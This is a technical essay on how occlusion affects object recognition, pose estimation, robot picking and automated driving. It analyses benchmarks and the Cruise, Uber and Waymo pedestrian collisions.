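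*Learning 6D Object Pose Estimation using 3D Object Coordinates* (Brachmann, Krull and colleagues, 2014) introduced a harder version of the LINEMOD dataset by also labelling the surrounding objects, many of them heavily occluded, in about 1,200 of its pictures. On this version the LINEMOD method found only 48.8% of the poses, according to *Learning Analysis-by-Synthesis for 6D Pose Estimation in RGB-D Images* (2015). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the occluded set has eight objects and the original has 15, but the drop is far too large to be mainly due to this difference.

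*T-LESS* (2017) measured the effect of occlusion more directly, on industrial parts without texture. A template method's recall rose in proportion to the visible share of the object, so even light occlusion reduced it. The eigenspace recogniser, by contrast, coped with light occlusion before failing suddenly.

### Letting the visible surface vote

Brachmann and colleagues' method uses a learned classifier to estimate, for each pixel, which object it belongs to and which point on that object's surface it shows. If the classifier labels three pixels as the spout, handle and lid of a teapot, and the depth camera gives their positions in the room, only one pose of the teapot fits all three points.

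Some labels will be wrong, so the program uses random sampling, as in RANSAC, to find the pose that fits most of the labels. Pixels on the cereal box can add wrong labels, but they don't change the labels of the teapot's visible pixels.

| Method | Correct poses on the occluded LINEMOD data |
|---|---|
| LINEMOD | 48.8% |
| Brachmann and colleagues | 63.2% |
| *Learning Analysis-by-Synthesis* | 73.0% |

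The method in the last row also checks each candidate pose by rendering the object in that pose and using a neural network to compare the result with the real picture. Its advantage over Brachmann and colleagues' method was largest when 50–60% of the object was out of view.

*Going Further with Point Pair Features* (2017) did about 3% better still on average, using only depth data. A point pair feature describes two points on a surface by the distance between them and three angles that depend on which way the surface faces at each point. The program looks up each pair from the scene in a table of pairs from the 3-D model, and each match counts as a vote for a pose.

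A pair of points can vote correctly only if both points are visible. If half of the object's surface is visible, about a quarter of its pairs remain (0.5 × 0.5), and if a fifth is visible, only 4% remain. Occlusion therefore weakens voting too, although the remaining votes still agree with one another.

*PVNet* (2018) brought voting to ordinary colour images. Each pixel on the object votes on the direction from itself to each of several chosen points, so the program can locate a point even when something hides it.

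### The Amazon Picking Challenges

In 2015 Amazon challenged robotics teams to a simplified version of its warehouse work. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 named products from 12 shelf bins without human help. The teams knew the 25 possible products in advance, and a file listed the contents of every bin.

A correct pick earned 10 points if the product was alone in its bin, 15 if there was one other item and 20 if there were more. The penalty was 3 points for dropping the product, 5 for damaging an item and 12 for taking out a wrong item without putting it back. In the fullest bins, a robot that always took out one item and kept it would gain points on average if it was right more than 37.5% of the time (12/32). A warehouse would need a far higher rate. Teams could also skip difficult items.

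| Team | Correct | Wrong | Dropped | Score (maximum 190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBO (Technical University of Berlin) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 148 |
| MIT | 7 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Grizzly | 3 | 1 | 2 | 35 |
| Team K | 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

The 26 teams together picked only 36 correct items, and about half of the teams scored nothing. The most frequently picked product was a glue bottle, which seven robots got. It stood upright and was alone in its bin in four of the five arrangements, so the lack of clutter was probably only part of the reason it was picked more often.

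It is hard to say how much of the failure came from perception. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, write that data on individual grasps were sparse, partly because a complex robot can fail in so many ways. Their evidence is a survey in which 25 teams ranked six aspects of the task by difficulty. Perception ranked hardest, averaging 4.52 out of 6, just ahead of grasping at 4.36. Computer vision was also the skill teams most often said they lacked, named by nine. Yet groups known for their work in vision did no better than others.

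Some perception problems came from variations in packaging. The rubber duck sometimes arrived in a plastic bag, which greatly affected recognition, and the crayons came in boxes with two different designs. Teams could choose which version to use, but a warehouse robot would have to cope with both.

In 2016 the bins were more cluttered, but the average picking score of the ten best teams rose by 38%. The winner picked 9 of 12 items, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). An Australian team won the last contest, in 2017, which added products that the teams first saw less than an hour before their run.

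### Getting by with less recognition

Many of the successful robots were designed to need less information about each object. To grip a box with two fingers, a robot has to locate both sides and check for room beside them, while a suction cup needs only one reachable patch of surface. Eight of the 13 teams that scored points in 2015 used suction, including the top three. But suction could not easily hold a pencil cup made of wire mesh, and a book lifted by its cover could fall open and hit the shelf.

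Depth cameras made it easier to separate objects from the background, which Murase and Nayar had no general way to do. The shape of the shelf was known, so a program could delete every measured point that belonged to it. RBO's robot combined depth with colour and edges to find the product, then fitted a 3-D box around the remaining points to choose a place for the suction cup. But deleting the shelf does not separate two products that touch, and many of the sensors failed on shiny packaging and black mesh.

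A robot can also pick up an item before identifying it. Team K's robot did this and put the item back if it was the wrong one. Only the gripper can hide part of an object held in the air. Team K still ended up with more wrong items than any other team.

Taking a new picture after every pick has a similar effect. If a bin holds identical parts, the robot can take the most visible one, which exposes the part underneath for the next picture. It never has to recognise a heavily occluded part, at least until one gets stuck. This helps much less when an order calls for a specific product at the bottom of the bin.

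In the stowing task of the 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge, robots moved products from a tote to the shelf in any order, while in the picking task they had to find named products. Team Delft scored 214 for stowing and 105 for picking, and found picking much harder. Stowing was probably easier partly because the robots could choose the order, though the tasks also differed in their scoring and in how easily an arm could reach the items.

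### Pose estimation since 2017

Researchers started the BOP benchmark (Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation) in 2017 to compare methods on the same data. *BOP* (2018) reported the first results, for 15 methods, the best of which found an average of 74.6% of the poses. That method used point pair features. *A Summary of the 4th International Workshop on Recovering 6D Object Pose* (2018) reports that methods of this type, as a group, beat template matching and learned methods. Scores fell quickly even at low levels of occlusion.

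Since then, the main change is that programs no longer need training on the objects they have to find. They get a 3-D model and five minutes to prepare. Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues (2025), in *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation*, report that the best such method scored 82.1 out of 100, close to the 85.6 of the best method trained on the objects. The bottleneck had become drawing a box around an unfamiliar object, for which the best detector had an average precision of 0.52, against 0.80 for one trained on the objects.

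The table shows average precision scores from BOP's online leaderboard, as of August 2026, for detecting unfamiliar objects and estimating their poses. The first column of scores is for the most accurate entry and the second is for a much faster one.

| Data set | What the pictures show | Most accurate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUD-L | One object at a time, changing light | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| YCB-V | Everyday objects, often occluded | 0.92 | 0.88 |
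| HB | Household objects | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| T-LESS | Industrial parts without texture | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| LM-O | The occluded LINEMOD pictures | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| ITODD | Dark industrial parts | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| IC-BIN | Objects heaped in a bin | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Average time per picture | | 194 s | 0.8 s |

The problem is nearly solved for single objects in the open, but not for heaped or occluded ones. Occlusion explains only some of the differences. YCB-V also contains heavy occlusion, but its objects are mostly printed packages and familiar shapes. Many parts in T-LESS look nearly alike.

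Even the scores on occluded data may overstate how well systems handle occlusion. *WALDO* (2025) points out that in many BOP data sets most objects are more than 90% visible, much as Hoiem and colleagues found with PASCAL. It therefore proposes calculating recall separately for ten bands of visibility and averaging the results.

In 2025 BOP's organisers added three image sets of industrial parts for bin picking and let methods combine several cameras (BOP, 2025). On the leaderboard for these sets, one family of methods scored 0.71 with a single view and 0.83 with several. Nearly all of the gain came from one set, IPD, where the score rose from 0.61 to 0.93. On XYZ-IBD, a set of metal parts that *BioDet* (2025) describes as randomly stacked and heavily occluded, the score stayed at 0.74. An earlier version of the method also gained almost nothing there. The cameras all look down into the bin,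 so a part under other parts is probably hidden from all of them. Extra views can still help determine a part's distance or rotation when it is ambiguous in a single picture.

Scores can also vary considerably with the metric, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found for a related bin-picking contest in *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose*. To their surprise, methods trained on the specific parts did worse than those trained on other objects.

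The 2026 edition, described in R6D's *11th Workshop on Recovering 6D Object Pose* (2026), replaces the 3-D model with a written description, such as "the tool for watering plants". *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models on this task. The best, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 72.6% when drawing a box in the picture but 12.4% when placing a 3-D box in the room, even though the 3-D test had a more lenient overlap rule.

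The models usually pointed in the right direction but misjudged the distance. In a single picture, an 8 cm cube at 78 cm looks the same as a 16 cm cube at 156 cm. The median object in the test was about 8 cm across and 78 cm away. For an object like that, a box of the right size has to be within about 5 cm of the right distance to overlap the true box by a quarter. The three models examined closely had median errors of 7–18%, or roughly 5 to 14 cm at that range. Adding the true distance to the question raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score to 58.7%. A robot with a depth camera avoids most of this problem because the camera measures distance directly.

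### Robots that skip the pose

Some recent robots use a **vision-language-action model**, which takes camera pictures and an instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and outputs the arm's movements without calculating a pose. It is trained mostly on demonstrations in which the objects are in full view.

In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test how these models cope with occlusion. They took tasks from the existing LIBERO benchmark and placed an extra object between the camera and the thing the robot had to pick up, its destination, or both. They replayed the original demonstration in each scene and kept only the scenes where it still succeeded. The extra object did not make these tasks physically impossible, so a failure most likely came from what the model could not see.

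The table shows how often each model succeeded using only the main camera. The last row is the researchers' own model, explained below.

| Model | Original tasks | All occluded tasks | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88% | 57% | 48% | 82% | 28% |
| π0 | 89% | 49% | 41% | 71% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 48% | 35% | 78% | 17% |
| OpenVLA | 93% | 41% | 29% | 67% | 13% |
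| π0.5 | 90% | 41% | 30% | 68% | 10% |
| With imagined view | 91% | 65% | 55% | 91% | 35% |

The ranking on the original tasks is a poor guide to the ranking under occlusion. Hiding the object hurt performance more than hiding the destination, presumably because grasping a bowl takes more precision than dropping one into a basket.

Success generally fell as occlusion increased from light to heavy. In the tasks that vary the object, most models did much worse under heavy occlusion, and in those that vary the goal, several failed almost completely. The labels are relative, however, as "light" means the quarter of tasks in each group whose targets were least hidden. In the group that varies the object, "light" includes targets up to 58% hidden, and "heavy" starts at 80%.

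One model uses a picture from one camera to generate the picture that a second camera, on the robot's wrist, would probably take. It then chooses the robot's movements from both pictures. It learned to do this from scenes recorded by both cameras. Under occlusion, its success rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of UniVLA, the best of the other models. In a smaller test, giving UniVLA the generated pictures raised its success rate from 55% to 62%.

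An imagined view cannot contain new evidence, because the model calculates it from the main camera's picture. It probably helps by making the model work out where the hidden object is likely to be before moving. With a real wrist camera, the same model succeeded in 74% of the occluded tasks instead of 65%. Li and colleagues warn that the imagined view may be wrong when the main picture shows very little, especially when both the object and the destination are hidden, and that a simulator lacks the sensor noise and variety of real objects.

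### Moving the camera or the obstacle

When an obstacle blocks its view, a robot can look from another side or push the obstacle away. In Li and colleagues' tests, the extra view from a real wrist camera raised the success of the models they compared by only 2 to 8 points on the original tasks, but by 22 to 46 points on the occluded tasks.

Li and colleagues list the drawbacks of capturing more views. Extra cameras need suitable positions, calibration and maintenance, and a moving camera needs extra hardware. A shelf bin that opens only at the front also limits where a camera can go, and, judging by the XYZ-IBD scores, more views may not help with a part at the bottom of a heap.

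Extra views also take time. The 2015 contest allowed 100 seconds per item, including arm movements. The multi-view method that scored 0.83 on the industrial parts took 161 seconds per picture, so it could not have processed even one picture within that limit. A single-view entry from the same family took one second but scored only 0.61. A newer multi-view method scored 0.88 in about 30 seconds. Participants timed the methods on their own computers, so these times are only a rough guide.

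Moving the obstacle is riskier because the robot has to grasp it first, and may know no more about it than about the target. If each grasp succeeds 90% of the time and two items lie on top of the target, all three grasps succeed only 73% of the time (0.9³). The robot can also drop or crush something on each attempt. Removing an item can shift the others, so the robot then has to take another picture and estimate their poses again.

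Correll and colleagues suggest that a second arm could hold the obstacle aside while the first reaches for the target. Fifteen of the teams in 2015 had robots with more than one arm, but few tried to use two arms at once, even to pick separate items.

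## San Francisco, October 2023: a pedestrian under an automated car

An automated car has to keep driving while its software works out where people are and where they will go next, whereas a picking robot can stop and take another picture when it can't tell what is in front of it. The car's software detects objects in the data from cameras, radar and **lidar** (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and labels each one, for example as a "pedestrian" or "vehicle". It links detections of the same object over time into a **track**, which records where the object has been and how fast it is moving. It then predicts the object's path and plans the car's movements around it. An error in a label or a track can therefore affect the car's steering and braking.

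### Two impacts in three seconds

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars crossed the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing the road against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled.

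Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct the collision from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) published the analysis with confidential technical passages blacked out. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 s | Lidar first detects the woman, and the software labels her correctly |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h, with the Cruise car travelling at 28 km/h |
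| −1.17 s | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 s | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 s | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
| +0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 s | The car stops for less than 0.1 seconds |
| +1.83 s | It moves off again, reaching 12 km/h |
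| +8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m |

Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid her completely. It concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, for a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available.

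Software can react much faster than that. The Nissan hit the woman about 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the Cruise car could have braked in time, so a car programmed to brake for a collision in the next lane should have been able to stop. Exponent writes that the Cruise car's impact with her may have been unavoidable even if its software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately, and their predicted paths pointed to a possible collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's path. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

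### Why the car moved again

The software tracked the woman steadily for about 35 seconds. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, it began to classify and track her only intermittently, presumably because a person tumbling over a car roof looks little like a pedestrian. Just before the automated car hit her, the software registered only an unknown object and an occupied space ahead. That made the car brake, but too late.

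When the bumper touched her, the software detected a collision and used the latest tracking data to work out which side of the car had been hit. At that moment, the lidar sensors used for this step could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The rest of her body was out of view, probably hidden by the front of the car. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

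A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its digital map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on.

A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs, but never labelled or tracked them. A monitoring program ordered an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the impact because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, which the program treated as a malfunction.

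Exponent concluded that the unreliable label did not cause the second movement. The collision software treated any object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable person, so an unknown object got the same response as a pedestrian. The wrong position led to the wrong response. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

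### A person pushing a bicycle in Tempe

Labels played a much larger part in an earlier collision in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The test operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the software's record of the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

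| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
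| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the Volvo's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, directly in its way |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. It then had to estimate her speed again, which it could not do from a single position.

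The discarded positions would have been enough to predict the collision. Judging by the road dimensions in the NTSB report, the woman walked about 3 m in the 1.7 seconds between her first detection and entering the left lane, or roughly 1.8 m per second. At that speed, she would cover another 7 m in the 3.9 seconds before impact. The left lane was 4.1 m wide, so this would put her nearly 3 m into the Volvo's lane. The Volvo was 74 m away when she entered the left lane, and could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding the software's braking limits.

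The software first predicted a conflict 1.5 seconds before the impact, and planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, there was no longer room to do so, and stopping in time would have required harder braking than the system allowed. In that situation, the software was designed to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during this delay. Afterwards, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of an impact. The Volvo hit the woman at 63 km/h.

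Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Mundy's aircraft detector involved the same trade-off between missed targets and false alarms. Most of the useful time had already passed when the delay began. Braking for the full 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed only to about 57 km/h, because the system also limited how quickly the braking force could build up.

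The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

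### From a weak label to a wrong plan

The two records suggest a common sequence. When a person does not look like a typical pedestrian, or is mostly out of the sensors' view, the classifier gives them an unstable label or none. The tracker then loses the person's speed or position, and the planner treats them as standing still, following a lane or beside the car. After the impact in San Francisco, the system was not tracking the legs under the car, so the planner moved the car off as if nobody were there.

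Neither case fits this sequence perfectly. The NTSB writes that Uber's system never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not allow for people crossing elsewhere. But it also says the software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. The NTSB does not explain why the label kept switching between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle". The bicycle beside her may have contributed, but that is a guess. In San Francisco, the label and the track both became unreliable, but only the track affected what the car did after the impact.

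A tracker can avoid much of this by keeping an object's past positions when its label changes. Something that has moved 3 m towards the car's lane is a hazard whether it is a bicycle, a person or a shopping trolley. But resetting the track may help if the label changed because the tracker jumped from a cyclist to a nearby parked car, since the old positions would make the parked car appear to be moving. A tracker that never resets therefore has to be good at matching detections to the right object.

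### Differences from the classical recognisers

A HOG detector works from a single image. The two cars collected data from several types of sensor over many seconds, which should let one sensor or moment make up for another. This works only if the data reaches the software that makes the decision. In San Francisco, a camera still showed the woman's legs when lidar had lost most of her. But the collision software relied on lidar tracks, and the legs in the camera image never became a track.

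The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view between the driver's seat and the woman in Tempe from her first detection until the impact, so that crash was not a case of occlusion. Neither investigation published the scores behind the labels, so nobody outside the companies can trace a wrong label to a particular part of the body, as Wang and colleagues could with their HOG block scores. Tests on vehicles found that neural networks often lose accuracy when only part of an object is visible, but neither report measures how much this contributed.

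Many of the decisions that contributed to the collisions had little to do with vision. Cruise's map was wrong, and its rules allowed the car to move after hitting someone. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two to one about five months before its collision. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber's radar and the Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the braking system could not prioritise conflicting commands.

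Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. But Thatcham Research re-created the collision on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

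### Repairs and consequences

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the Tempe collision. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test a week later, and in May 2018 the company closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 vehicle operators. Uber resumed testing that December with two people in each car.

By then, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It had removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even if that would only reduce the force of an impact, and allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast. It also kept the Volvo's own safety systems on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe collision, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and started braking in time to avoid her.

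Uber ran that simulation on a case its engineers already knew in detail. It also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But its cars were by then driving no faster than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 72 km/h, the speed at which the Volvo had approached the woman in Tempe.

Cruise's troubles came partly from what it told regulators. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV wrote in its order that the video Cruise had shown it ended with the car's first stop, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It found that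 Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging at their meeting with the DMV, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Department of Justice was among the agencies investigating the company. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the outside investigators' reports did not cover safety engineering recommendations.

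Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles on 7 November. *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), the recall letter from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the defect as a risk that the car would try to pull over after a crash. Cruise updated its supervised test cars over the air and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

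Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 16 to 160 million km. Its cars had driven a little over 8 million km before the San Francisco collision. Even at a rate of one such collision every 16 million km, a fleet would have about a 60% chance of driving 8 million km without one.

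## Santa Monica, January 2026: a child hidden behind a stopped vehicle

In Santa Monica, California, a driverless car hit a child who had been out of sight until she was almost in front of it. In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the sensors had first detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the car hit her, but the software made poor use of the data.

### The collision on 24th Street

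The fullest public description of the collision is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Jaguar operated by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school. It then turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). The weather was clear and the road was dry.

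Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She then crossed quickly between the fifth vehicle and the fourth, a large SUV (a Chevrolet Suburban). The Waymo car was passing the queue from front to back, so the SUV was between it and the girl.

The car braked but still hit her near its right front headlight. She had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The car stopped almost at once and stayed there, unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco. A Waymo employee in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

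### Where the accounts differ

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the girl came from behind a "tall SUV" and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. According to Waymo's model of human drivers, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

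In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation on 28 January, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a "double parked" SUV. The NTSB's account, that the SUV was waiting in a queue, is probably right, because the NTSB had video from a school security camera and from the Waymo car. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also places the SUV in a travel lane and mentions other vehicles stopped in the opposing lane.

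The difference affects how cautious the car should have been, because a double-parked vehicle near a school suggests that someone is about to get in or out, whereas most people in a queue at a stop sign stay in their seats. But NHTSA also lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, so there were signs of children on foot either way.

Early reports also conflicted on simpler facts. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*, citing the police, gave the time as 7:40 and said nobody had reported an injury. It added that the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard.

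### The investigations

NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and also examines how they are meant to behave near schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what this car did after the impact. NHTSA later asked Waymo, among other things, how it maps school zones and how its software recognises children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

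The NTSB's separate task is to find the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. In September 2026, its page still listed every aspect of the collision as under investigation. The California DMV and Highway Patrol also met with Waymo and reviewed the case, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

NHTSA's investigation had no reported outcome by 9 November, when Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned it alongside a new inquiry into Waymo cars that pass school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo had recalled its software over this in December 2025, but most of the violations happened after the company said it had finished installing the fix.

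Like the Suburban, a school bus can hide a child crossing in front of it from a driver coming up behind. The traffic rule solves this by requiring drivers to stop for the flashing lights whether or not they can see a child.

### How far a car travels before it stops

No recogniser can find a child who is completely hidden. Better detection helps once part of her is visible, as it does with the partly hidden pedestrians that HOG detectors missed. By then, whether the car can stop depends largely on its speed.

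Suppose a car needs 0.3 seconds between first seeing the child and braking at full strength, and then loses 8 metres per second of speed every second. These are assumptions, not Waymo's figures, though they are reasonable for quick software on a dry road. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the stopping distance in metres is

*d* = 0.3*v* + *v*²/(2 × 8)

The last column of the table shows how fast the car would hit a child who comes into view 5.4 m ahead of the point of impact. At that distance, the assumptions give an impact speed of 6 mph for a car travelling at 17 mph before braking, which matches Waymo's figures.

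| Speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total | Impact speed at 5.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 2.0 m | 2.8 m | 4.8 m | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | 2.3 m | 3.6 m | 5.9 m | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 2.7 m | 5.0 m | 7.7 m | 13 mph |
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 7.8 m | 11.2 m | 21 mph |

The car needed about another half a metre to stop in time. At 15 mph it would have stopped with about 0.6 m to spare, and this doesn't depend much on the assumed delay and braking. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo car's braking reduced it by at least 17² − 6² = 253, more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. The lower speed would also have given the girl, who was nearly across, more time to get clear.

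The conclusion depends on Waymo's two speeds, both approximate. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph but has not published an impact speed. The conclusion also assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the slower car.

By the same arithmetic, the girl was in view for about 0.9 seconds. If the car was passing a metre from the queue, she covered roughly 2.5 m in that time, which is plausible for a running child.

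The attentive human in Waymo's comparison also has to react very quickly. To slow to 14 mph before hitting the girl, a driver who brakes as hard as the car would have to start braking less than 0.6 seconds after she appeared. Waymo's model may treat braking differently, but if anything the comparison seems to favour the human. Its weakness is that the human also starts at 17 mph.

### Was 17 mph too fast?

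Soon after the collision, FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* raised the question of speed, because drivers in Santa Monica may not exceed 15 mph in school zones when children are present. The NTSB later reported that the impact happened about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of the 15 mph stretch, in a part of the school zone with a 25 mph limit.

So the car was well under the limit where it hit the girl, but it may have been speeding a moment earlier. On the assumptions above, it left the 15 mph stretch about 7 m before the girl came into view. It could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph in that distance and obeyed both limits, or it could already have been doing 17 mph in the 15 mph stretch.

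Koopman doesn't think obeying the speed limit settles the matter. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash physically unavoidable means little if a careful and competent driver would have responded earlier to the risks of the place. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos of drop-off time and avoided the panic stop, or taken a different route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

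Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended the car's speed to KQED. He said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. The table supports the second point, since a car travelling at the 25 mph limit would have hit her at about 21 mph.

These positions are compatible. The car probably did better than a typical driver would have, but may have done worse than a careful one. The disagreement is about which driver a driverless car should have to match. I would put more weight on the careful driver, since slowing by only 2 mph may have been enough.

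### Planning for people who may be there

An ordinary planner treats a place as empty if the software has detected nobody there. **Occlusion-aware planning** treats a place as empty only if the sensors can see that it is, and assumes that someone may be in any place they can't see.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions that show why occlusion matters at junctions. In 2023 and 2024, Waymo cars hit a car hidden by a city bus, a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck, and a car hidden by an SUV in the next lane. All the injuries were minor. The reports assign no blame, and the human drivers involved in some of these collisions did not avoid them either.

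Their planner tracks every position that a hidden road user could occupy. Suppose a lorry hides 20 m of a side street, and the software allows for cyclists riding at up to 6 m per second. If the car saw that the whole street was empty one second ago, a cyclist coming from the far end can have covered at most 6 m of the hidden stretch. The nearest 14 m must still be empty, so the car can move forward a little. A second later, the stretch known to be empty shrinks to 8 m unless the car has seen more of the street.

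The planner then considers two futures. In the favourable one, visible road users behave as predicted and no hidden road users emerge. In the other, hidden road users may do anything that their assumed speeds and the traffic rules allow. The planner accepts a plan only if, at every step, the car could still avoid a collision in the second future.

Many systems use a separate safety monitor that overrides the planner when a plan looks dangerous. If the planner ignores possible hidden road users, the monitor may have to brake sharply at the last moment. A planner that takes them into account can slow down early and gently. It can also allow for the view around the lorry improving over the next second, so it needs to slow down less than it would if the view stayed the same.

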